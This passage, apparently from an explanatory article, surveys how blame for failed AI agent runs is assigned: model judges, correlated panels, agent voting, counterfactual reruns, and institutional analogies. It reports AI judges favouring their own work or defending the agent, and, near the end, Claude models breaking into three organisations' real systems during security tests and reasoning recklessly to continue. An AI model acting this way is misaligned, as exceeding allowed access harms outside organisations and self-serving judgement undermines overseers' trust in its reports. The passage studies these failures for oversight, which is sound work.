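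A prompt reminding the judge of its bias corrected none of the unjustified votes, much as reminders did little for law students who had argued one side of a case. Barzdukas and colleagues studied one small model and did not control for judge uncertainty, although several of them later helped develop such a control. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of the leading commercial models lack.

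### Replacing the judge

If a different model judges an agent's work, it may still favour work that resembles its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared the scores that judges gave other models with how similarly each judge and the model it scored behaved. The average correlation was 0.84, and a relationship remained after the researchers accounted for the judged models' accuracy. Replacing an agent's self-review with a review by a very similar model may therefore change little.

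Company names are a poor guide to which models are similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* gives the example of one model from Google and another from Writer, a smaller company, with no publicly known connection between them. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. To find a judge whose mistakes differ from the agent's, a developer has to test both on questions with known answers.

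### Why a panel is worth less than its size

A panel of judges should reduce the effect of both favouritism and error. If one of three judges has a stake in the verdict, its vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. But the other two help much less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose nine judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that all nine are wrong in the same 10% of cases, and that their errors are independent in the rest. Each judge can still be right 80% of the time overall, but the majority will be right only about 90% of the time. Adding more judges who also get those cases wrong will never raise that above 90%.

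Researchers often summarise the loss as an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges count as nine if the correlation ρ between them is 0, and as one if it is 1. The effective number describes how precisely a panel's average error can be measured, so it doesn't translate directly into the accuracy of a majority vote. It does show how quickly extra judges stop adding information, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ however many judges there are.

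| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges (five models, two prompts each) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The first and last rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and the middle row comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). The three leading models, from three different companies, were each right about 92% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

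Kohli tested a panel of nine judges on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was right on 72.0% of the main set, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. A panel of judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Methods that give better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

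People disagree about many of these questions, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings that most of the 100 people didn't share. This makes the test less clean, but also more like an inquiry into an ambiguous request, where a panel of models could agree on a reading the user never intended.

Panels do no better on some questions with firmer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so correct models were often outvoted. An investigator should therefore read the dissenting explanations as well as count the votes.

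Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's errors more independent, but this only helps if the weaker models are accurate enough. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven had an effective size of 3.8. On one dataset, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models from different companies. On the other, it was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, because its weaker members made more mistakes.

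*JuryProbe* (2026) uses a panel more selectively. It estimates when judges are likely to miss the same false claim and checks their approvals in those cases against source material. This takes more resources than a vote, but it gives the judges new evidence where their agreement is least reliable.

### Letting the agents involved vote

In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), when a group of agents fails at a task, the agents themselves vote on which component caused the failure. Each sees mainly the part of the record in which it took part, whereas the panels above consist of outsiders who all read the same material. All the agents in a group run on the same model.

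First, a separate model reads a description of the system and lists everything that could have gone wrong, including agents, equipment and people. Each agent then writes a self-assessment without seeing the others'. In it, the agent reviews its own conduct, notes anything odd in the others' conduct with evidence from the record, and lists any suspects. The agents then vote in private, each marking one or more components as the cause, or none, and the marks are added up. The researchers had planned to give slightly more weight to agents that accused themselves, but the weights never changed a result, so a plain count works as well.

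They tested this on three sets of failures. The first came from a simulated clinic where agents planned robot-assisted walking therapy for children with cerebral palsy, and the second came from a trading system with twelve agents. The researchers injected the faults in both, such as an analyst that invents a corporate scandal. The third set was 121 cases from the Who&When benchmark, in which the failures arose naturally and human experts identified the agent responsible. The researchers compared the results with those of a single outside judge that ran on the same model as the agents and read the whole record once.

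| Task | Model | One outside judge | Independent votes | Votes after reading all self-assessments | Votes after questioning each other too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| Clinic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | 63.3% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
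| Clinic | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 46.7% | 44.7% | 29.3% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 30.7% | 32.0% | 18.7% |
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 47.9% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 49.6% | 46.3% | 50.4% |

Independent voting beat the outside judge in all nine rows, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one, GPT-OSS 120B on the Who&When cases.

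Part of the advantage comes from the scoring. The tally names exactly as many components as were at fault, a number the outside judge was not given. If the outside judge named the right analyst and one component that was not at fault, its answer counted as wrong, but if the agents' votes pointed to the same two components, the tally would keep only the one with more votes. The outside judge also seems to have had trouble with long records. On the trading system, GPT-OSS 120B, acting as the outside judge, blamed the analyst of company accounts in 68 of the 85 runs in which another component was at fault.

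Across the clinic and the trading system, independent voting used between 5 and 23 times as many tokens as a single outside judge. On the trading system with DeepSeek, the outside judge used about 40,000 tokens per case and independent voting about 583,000. A fairer comparison would give the same number of tokens to several outside judges, each reading a different part of the record. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the agents' involvement and how much from dividing up the record and taking more votes.

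Giving judges different material to read may do more to keep them from making the same errors than using different models as judges. Nine different outside models reading the same sentences gave little more than two votes' worth of information, while twelve copies of one model did well when each had read different material.

### How sharing reports spoiled the vote

On the trading system, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B each scored 49 percentage points lower when agents read one another's self-assessments before voting. Most self-assessments mentioned a harmless oddity in the records: a data feed had reported company results from after the simulated date. Agents voting alone generally named the component whose fault they thought most serious, and they were usually right. After reading the self-assessments, many kept their original choice and added a component that other agents had mentioned. For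 DeepSeek, this was usually the analyst of company accounts, which had used the odd data.

An invented example shows why this does so much damage. Suppose seven of twelve agents correctly blame the risk manager and five blame nobody. The risk manager wins by seven votes to none. After reading the reports, the seven also blame the accounts analyst, and the other five blame only the analyst. The analyst now wins by twelve votes to seven, so the group reaches the wrong answer even though all seven still blame the risk manager.

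When the DeepSeek agents voted independently, they were never unanimous. After reading the reports, they were unanimous in 55% of cases, but their accuracy had fallen to 36.3%, so unanimity was a poor sign of reliability here.

Letting the agents question one another before they voted partly restored the results for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B on the trading system, but it made the results worse in the clinic for all three models. It also raised token use for a trading case with DeepSeek to 3.3 million. The full procedure was not significantly better than independent voting in any of the nine rows.

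The prompts may partly explain the size of the collapse. The shared summary ended with a list of components that several agents had flagged, which highlighted the popular suspect, and the ballot let an agent name more than one component. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest leaving out the list and asking for a single cause, but have not tested either change. Sharing reports made no significant difference in the clinic or the Who&When cases, which had no similarly obvious false lead.

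### Several witnesses and one interested judge

The agents in these experiments had weaker reasons to protect themselves than many interested judges do. They received no reward for escaping blame or penalty for accepting it. They were instructed that the safety of the system mattered most and that they might need to acknowledge their own mistakes, and one of the three sample reports was a confession. In the clinic and the trading system, the guilty agent was also reviewing a fault the researchers had planted. Khullar and colleagues found that leniency mostly disappeared when models rated another model's patch as if it were their own, so planted faults may make agents look more honest than they would be about their own mistakes. In Who&When, where the failures were natural, independent voting had a smaller advantage of 7 to 25 percentage points.

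The most direct evidence would be how often the guilty agent named itself, but the paper and its supplement don't give that figure, although they break down the results by fault and by role. Overall accuracy doesn't show it either, because in a group of twelve the guilty agent has only one vote. Even if it never named itself, the other eleven would usually still identify it if they had seen enough.

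The clinic comes closer to a hard test, because only three agents vote there. In three of the injected scenarios, two of the three voters were at fault. Over all three models, independent voting identified exactly the right pair in 29 of 90 of these runs (32%). When the faults lay with one agent and with either the equipment or a parent, it did so in 61 of 150 (41%). The difference could be chance or could reflect how hard the particular faults were to spot. The outside judge identified none of the 90 pairs, although the tally had an advantage because it used the fact that there were two culprits. Voting was therefore still of some use when most of the voters were at fault, at least among agents with nothing to gain from avoiding blame.

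These results support asking each party separately what happened, before it hears what the others think, and collecting the answers by a rule that no party controls. This preserves what each party knows and keeps one party's suspicion from spreading to the rest. The results don't support letting one party decide, because individual agents were much less reliable than the group. On the trading system with DeepSeek, only 35% of independent votes named exactly the right component, compared with 85.3% of the tallies.

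Many failures have no group of witnesses. When a single agent misreads a user's request, the only witnesses are the agent and the user, and each may have a reason to blame the other. Asking a second copy of the agent adds a vote but no new evidence.

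## Testing explanations by rerunning the failure

An experiment can add evidence that neither the agent nor the user controls. Each explanation implies that a particular change would have prevented the failure, so an investigator can make that change, rerun the task and see whether it succeeds. Researchers call this a counterfactual rerun. The result doesn't depend on who suggested the change, so the explanation can come from anyone, including agents voting on the cause or a model reporting what influenced it.

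In the Pyreverse task, for example, if the agent misread the complaint, correcting its reading should make the patch pass. If the complaint was incomplete, adding the missing detail should make the patch pass, and if the test was faulty, repairing the test should.

### The procedure

1. Record the run, including every request to a model or tool, every reply, the files and the settings.
2. Before rerunning anything, write down each explanation and the change that should make the run succeed if the explanation is true.
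3. Restore the run to the point just before the suspected cause, and check that it still behaves as it did originally.
4. Change one thing and let the same agent continue. Repeat this many times, and run an unchanged version equally often.
5. Compare the two success rates.

The unchanged runs are necessary because agents behave somewhat randomly. If an agent would pass a task 20% of the time by trying again, a useless repair that gets three attempts has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of appearing to work. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran 536 failures of multi-agent systems from the beginning with the model's temperature at zero, and the same failure recurred only 67.97% of the time.

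Their tool, SymTrace, restores a run more closely. It restarts the system but returns the recorded replies from models and tools instead of requesting new ones, and it stops if a request differs from the recorded one. It makes the change at the suspected step, and the models and tools respond live from then on. One change at a suspected step repaired 20.15% of the failures, while starting again from the beginning repaired at most 6.90% within three attempts, even when the system received criticism of its failed answer.

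Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, compare each repair with a placebo, in which the agent's original action is replayed at the same step:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Researchers asked 13 recent models to diagnose 62 failures in a simulated online shop. For each failure, the model chose one step and a replacement action, and the original agent then continued from there five times. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. As a placebo, the researchers also restarted runs from a random step without changing anything, and 27.7% of them succeeded. Without this placebo, they would have credited such successes to the diagnosis.

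### The failed patch in numbers

Suppose an investigator runs the Pyreverse task 40 times under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Passes (of 40) | Change in success rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 2 | – | – |
| Agent's reading of the complaint corrected | 4 | +5 | −6 to +16 |
| Function name added to the complaint | 28 | +65 | +49 to +81 |
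| Test accepts any function name | 30 | +70 | +55 to +85 |

If p₁ is the success rate with the change, p₀ the rate without it, and n the number of runs in each condition, the interval extends on either side of the difference by about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

Correcting the agent's reading made no clear difference, so there is little reason to think that a misreading caused the failure. The other two changes both worked because each removed the mismatch over the function's name, one by changing the complaint and the other by changing the test. The experiment largely clears the agent of blame, but it cannot show whether the complaint should have given the name or the test should not have required it, because that depends on what a fair task should contain.

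Five runs per condition would have been too few to detect a smaller effect. If three of five runs passed with a change and one of five passed without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 26% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50%, an investigator needs about 40 runs per condition. Canale and Soulis could use five because they averaged over 62 failures, but five runs give much weaker evidence about any one failure.

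### Which error was decisive

Research on failure attribution, the task of identifying which component and which step caused a failed run, mostly uses a definition from the Who&When benchmark of 2025. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. *HPFA* (2026) expresses the same idea roughly as

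decisive step = the smallest j for which some replacement of step j makes the run succeed

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. The misreading was the decisive error, and the agents that repeated it only passed it on.

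Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, assign blame differently when a later component was supposed to catch the mistake. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 3 and a verifier approves it at step 5. Correcting either step would save the run. Under the earliest-error rule, the research agent is to blame, but Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier approved the invented fact.

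Both rules are reasonable, because the earliest error shows where the mistake came from and the missed chance shows which safeguard failed. But if one company supplied the research agent and another the verifier, each would have a reason to prefer the rule that makes the other responsible. If the last check was a user's approval, a developer could use the missed-chance rule to blame the user. Since the same experimental results can support either verdict, the parties should agree on the definition before they know which of them it will favour.

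Some failures have no single step at which success became impossible. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed the actions of customer-service agents in 596 failures to look for the step that made the goal unreachable. They found one in only 66 cases (11.1%). In the rest, the agent typically stopped or passed the customer to a human while it could still have finished the task, and the failure label by convention marks the point where it gave up.

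That convention can make a judge look much better or worse than it is. On three sets of runs in which agents mostly gave up, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, with no need to read the runs. A Mistral model that read them matched the label only 41% of the time on one set. This rose to 85% once the researchers told it that giving up counted as the decisive step, so much of its apparent error came from using a different definition of that step.

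### Judges that only read the log

Who&When contains 184 failures. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated teams of agents and average 8.7 steps, while 58 come from hand-built systems and average 51.6 steps. Annotators read the logs separately and settled their disagreements by discussion, but did not rerun the tasks to test their answers.

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, tested their own method and ten others on the benchmark. CoLFA gives a model the steps that contributed to the final answer, linked by what the agents passed to one another. The table shows how often each method named the labelled step, with the original results and simple rules as reported by Naagarajan and Streif:

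| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first step (short logs) or the last (long logs) | 16% | 12% |
| Results published with the benchmark, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, whole log in one prompt | 39.7% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with CoLFA | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | 54.8% | 29.3% |

Accuracy has improved, but better models are only part of the reason. With the whole log in one prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the right step in only 2 of the 58 long logs, the same number as two smaller models. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised GPT-4o's accuracy on long logs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and reminding the model of the annotators' instructions. Special training also helps. *AgenTracer* (2026) trained a small model on failures whose causes were identified through replays and planted faults, and that model outperformed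 much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels. *DoVer* reviewed 29 of the cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched 7% of the uncertain labels and 53% of the rest. In nine of the uncertain cases, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible decisive error.

Locating the error is even harder in longer runs. On LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, CoLFA identified the right step at most 23.6% of the time. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet corrected the steps CoLFA identifies and rerun the tasks.

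*Who&When Pro* (2026) instead establishes causes by intervention. It replays a successful run exactly up to a certain step, inserts an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the runs that then fail, so the inserted error is known to have caused the failure. This method produced 12,326 failures.

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that models already score close to the maximum on the benchmark's single-agent runs. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that reveal the answers. In runs from one system, the agent wrote no reasoning after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

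A model can also agree with others about the cause of a failure without being as good at repairing it. Canale and Soulis scored their 13 models by how often each chose the same step as most of the others. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on this measure but eighth on how much its repairs helped.

### Causes that work together

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that interact. Suppose an agent has a vague instruction and a broken search tool, and succeeds 10% of the time. Clarifying only the instruction raises this to 30%, repairing only the tool leaves it at 10%, and doing both raises it to 80%. Someone who repaired only the tool would wrongly conclude that the broken tool was harmless.

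Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total improvement among the repairs. Each repair's value is the average of what it adds over every order in which someone could make the repairs:

value of a repair = average of (success rate after adding it − success rate just before)

In the example, clarifying the instruction adds 20 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 45. Repairing the tool adds 0 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the total improvement of 70 points. Ten suspected causes would have 1,024 combinations, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample.

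In September 2025, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, used Shapley values to look for the agent responsible for a failure. Each agent's score is

Shapley value × (simulated result if the agent had performed normally − actual result)

and it counts only if the simulated result is good enough to be a success. A separate procedure then ranks the steps. The method named the labelled step up to 36.2% of the time, but the reference was annotators' labels and the corrected results were simulations, so no intervention on the real agents confirmed the causes.

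The causal model behind these simulations is also puzzling. It reverses the direction of data flow between agents, on the grounds that causes run opposite to the data. But in the researchers' own example, bad data from one agent makes the next agent fail, so cause and data travel in the same direction.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns the agent from a suspected step and uses Shapley values when steps interact. So far, it has been validated only on artificial systems with known causes.

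### Checking hypotheses and accepting several answers

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, May 2026) proposed identifying what went wrong before identifying who was responsible. A model receives a list of possible errors, such as departing from the task's requirements. For each error, it reads the whole log and decides whether the log supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that some agent made that error. It names an agent only when the log supports the claim.

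Leaving a question open is useful because the log often doesn't contain the answer. In the real coding sessions, more than a quarter of failures had no visible cause. Naming the agent last might also reduce favouritism, though Qiao and colleagues did not test this. The only check on each hypothesis is another model's reading of the log. That can give good evidence that an error occurred, but not that the run would have succeeded without it.

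*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., March 2026) questions whether there is always one right answer about which step caused a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they considered responsible in 289 failed runs, giving a reason and a better action for each. They disagreed about the responsible steps in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expects the agents to start with a web search blames a different step from one who accepts starting with code.

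Their benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps all these answers and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them. When models answered several times, they found many of the experts' answers, so scoring against a single label probably understates the models' ability. But the annotators identified the causes by judgement alone, without testing them through any intervention. A list of defensible answers also lets a judge with a stake in the outcome choose the most convenient one.

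Reruns can shorten that list. The *DoVer* system turns each hypothesis into an edit to a plan or message, keeps everything before the edit, and reruns the agents from there. It turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes on two sets of tasks and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the hypotheses. The others remained undecided, partly because a failed repair refutes a hypothesis only if the agents actually carried out the change. If an agent ignores a clearer instruction, for example, the original may still have been unclear.

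More than one hypothesis about the same failure can pass the test. In one failure that Canale and Soulis describe, the shop's agent either didn't send a customer an email about compensation or sent an incomplete one. Rewriting the email at step 43 raised the number of successful continuations from one in five to all five. Making the agent look up an order at step 34 raised it from none to three.

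### Repairs that work for the wrong reason

The usual definition of a decisive error, taken literally, allows any replacement for a step, including one that contains the full solution. An investigator could then "repair" the first step of almost any run and blame whoever took it. Canale and Soulis prevent this by limiting the replacement to one action and deleting free text that could give the agent advice.

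A repair can still work without a full understanding of the failure. In 17 of the failures on the hardest level, the agent had never opened an attachment that it needed. Just making it open one often helped, and two models that could not see images repaired failures on this level about as well as the others. A working repair is enough for a developer who wants the agent to succeed, but it doesn't establish the earliest cause of the failure, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge.

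An investigator can test a suspicious repair by varying it. If a clearer instruction works, a rewording with the same information should work too, and an equally long instruction without it should not. The repair should also help with other tasks that have the same fault.

### Runs that cannot be repeated

Some failures have effects that nobody can undo, such as a payment or a message to a customer. The model may also have changed since the failure, or its provider may have withdrawn it. An investigator can still recreate similar cases and measure how often each change helps. This shows what usually causes such failures, but it may not explain the original one.

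Even a restored run may differ from the original in ways that are hard to notice. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. Five copies restored from each saved state always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

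The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments. Restoring that position removed the differences. The final results were the same in every case, so someone who compared only those would have missed the problem. The work did not involve a language model, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change a model's behaviour. They recommend that anyone who bases an explanation on reruns first report how closely an unchanged rerun matches the original.

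### Who chooses the tests

An interested party can influence an honest experiment by choosing which explanations to test. A developer might test whether the user's request was vague and whether a tool was broken, but never test whether a different model would have handled both. If clarifying the request helps, the developer can truthfully say that an experiment confirmed its explanation.

A party can also test many repairs and report only the one that worked. If ten useless repairs each have a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will.

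A model judge may introduce the same bias when it writes the list. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a coding failure was the agent's fault or the task's, some of which could run code and tests. The best judge agreed with human annotators nearly as well as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.833 compared with 0.929 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Weaker judges tended to blame the task and construct plausible defences of the agent. Running code helped some models more than others.

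To limit this influence, each party could add its own explanations to the list before the reruns begin. The parties could also agree in advance on what to change, how many times to rerun the failure and how to measure success, and publish every result. The measure of success should not be a test that is in dispute. These rules work only if whoever holds the logs and software allows the reruns. After a serious failure, that is often the company with the most to lose.

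## Independent investigation of accidents, company accounts and AI incidents

Courts do not let a party with a stake in a case decide it, a rule lawyers call *nemo iudex in causa sua* (nobody may judge their own cause). In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied it to London's College of Physicians, which had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence. Coke objected that the College could not be both judge and party, since it tried such cases and kept half of the fines.

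The rule does not require proof that the judge was biased. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. The Lords did not suppose that the shares had influenced him, and they reached the same result when they examined the dispute themselves. In 1927 the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction by an Ohio mayor who earned $12 from the case only because he convicted. Where the interest is less direct, English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. They do not rely on the judge's own opinion, which is sensible because people are poor at detecting their own bias.

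The rule against judging one's own case has an exception for necessity. The US Supreme Court relied on it in 1980 to rule on the pay of federal judges, because every judge who could have heard the case had the same interest in it. The rule also binds only courts and public bodies that decide people's rights. A company that investigates its own product can reach its own verdict unless a statute or an agreement brings in someone else.

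### Crash investigators and the companies that help them

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause. Congress set up the Board in 1967 alongside the new Department of Transportation, then separated the two by law in 1974. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so the FAA's own mistakes may be among the possible causes of a crash. The Board can recommend changes but cannot impose them, so it has no safety rules of its own to defend.

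Manufacturers and airlines employ far more specialists than the Board does, so the Board admits them to its investigations as parties. A party's products, employees or activities must have been involved in the accident, and it must send technical staff. Lawyers and representatives of insurers or claimants may not take part. The parties' engineers join groups led by the Board's investigators, who establish facts such as the position of a valve or the history of a repair. The Board's staff then analyse those facts without the parties. Each party may submit its own explanation, which the Board publishes, and the Board's members vote on the cause. A member who disagrees may attach a dissent to the report.

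The Board keeps the parties out of its analysis, and their explanations often show why. In 1994 USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh and killed all 132 people on board. Boeing argued that a pilot had probably held the rudder to one side, while the pilots' union blamed the rudder system. Each explanation cleared the party that proposed it. In 1999, after four and a half years, the Board found that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilot's command.

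A party to an investigation can be removed for publishing its own conclusions early. After a fatal crash in California in 2018, Tesla announced that the driver must have been inattentive, and the Board removed the company from the investigation. (Tesla said that it had already withdrawn.) The Board later agreed that the driver was distracted, probably by a game on his phone. But it also found that Tesla's Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier, and that the company's method of checking drivers' attention was ineffective. Tesla's explanation was partly true, but it left out the causes Tesla was responsible for.

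American law bars the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages, so a finding about safety does not decide who pays. This should make it easier for people to admit mistakes. However, lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study by Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (1999), warned that parties expecting to be sued have an incentive to influence the investigation, and recommended that the Board make more use of universities and government laboratories. Parties also see evidence long before the victims' families, who cannot be parties.

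The Board also depends on the parties to reveal what they know. An investigator can keep a party out of the analysis and still reach the wrong answer if the party does not hand over a document. TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded in 1996 when vapour in its central fuel tank ignited. Boeing had studied the heating of that tank in a military version of the aircraft in 1980, but the Board did not receive the study until 1999.

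Even official investigators can have a stake in the findings. Ethiopia's accident bureau, which investigated the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, belonged to the government that owned the airline. The NTSB took part on behalf of the United States, where the aircraft had been built and certified. The Ethiopian report blamed the aircraft's flight-control software, and the NTSB agreed but thought the report neglected the crew's performance. The Ethiopian bureau left out the NTSB's comments, so the NTSB published them itself, which let readers compare the two accounts.

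### Auditors whose clients pay them

Company auditors are supposed to be independent, but the companies they check pay them and, before 2002, could also buy consulting from them. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen risked losing all of this income if it rejected Enron's accounts.

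In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bans auditors from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial systems, which could leave an auditor checking its own work. Auditors may still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand over after five years. A new public board inspects the audit firms. The company still pays the auditor, but a committee of independent directors now chooses the auditor and sets the fee, which managers often did before.

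How much these rules improved audits is hard to tell, because they arrived almost together and few audits have a reference verdict to compare them with. The evidence for the ban on consulting is mixed. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail. There is also little support for changing partners. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used inspection data and found no sign that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, or that a new partner's fresh look improved it.

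There is better evidence for inspections. Some countries have blocked American inspectors from visiting local auditors of US-listed companies. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the inspectors could visit. The auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often warned that a client might fail.

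Unlike these studies, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) changed who paid the auditors. It was an experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

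The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the payment mattered. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents paid a flat fee still favoured the side they worked for, which suggests that the random assignment and repeat measurements accounted for part of the effect. An AI company that wants a credible outside check may therefore need to give up control over who investigates as well as over the fee.

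### How OpenAI and Anthropic explained their incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left one of its test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests.

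Anthropic's first explanation was a mistake in the set-up. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left access open. Anthropic considered it arguably reasonable that Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It therefore classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It also stressed that its newest model had stopped after recognising that its target was real, but acknowledged that an older model had recognised this and continued.

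In September, Anthropic revised this explanation. It now thought Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. Anthropic also reran parts of the newest model's attack. The model did not stop in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour in July may have been luck.

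Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have relied on what Claude had written to make such strong claims in July about what Claude believed. It had treated a witness's account as a finding. One reason to take the correction seriously is that it made Anthropic's own product look worse.

The two explanations are compatible, since either a sealed test environment or a more careful model would have prevented the harm. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 with a reminder of the limits just before its next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. The blame falls on Irregular, on whoever wrote the instructions or on Claude's training, depending on which cause is emphasised. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises where the tests came from, because the same partner had built all of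 them. Anthropic searched Claude's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

Only Anthropic had the records needed for most of this work. It agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigate for eight weeks, which both sides could agree to extend. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who were free to share confidential information. The agreement helped uncover a fourth incident before METR had reported anything. Anthropic found it while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set that its first search had missed.

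### The outside investigation at OpenAI

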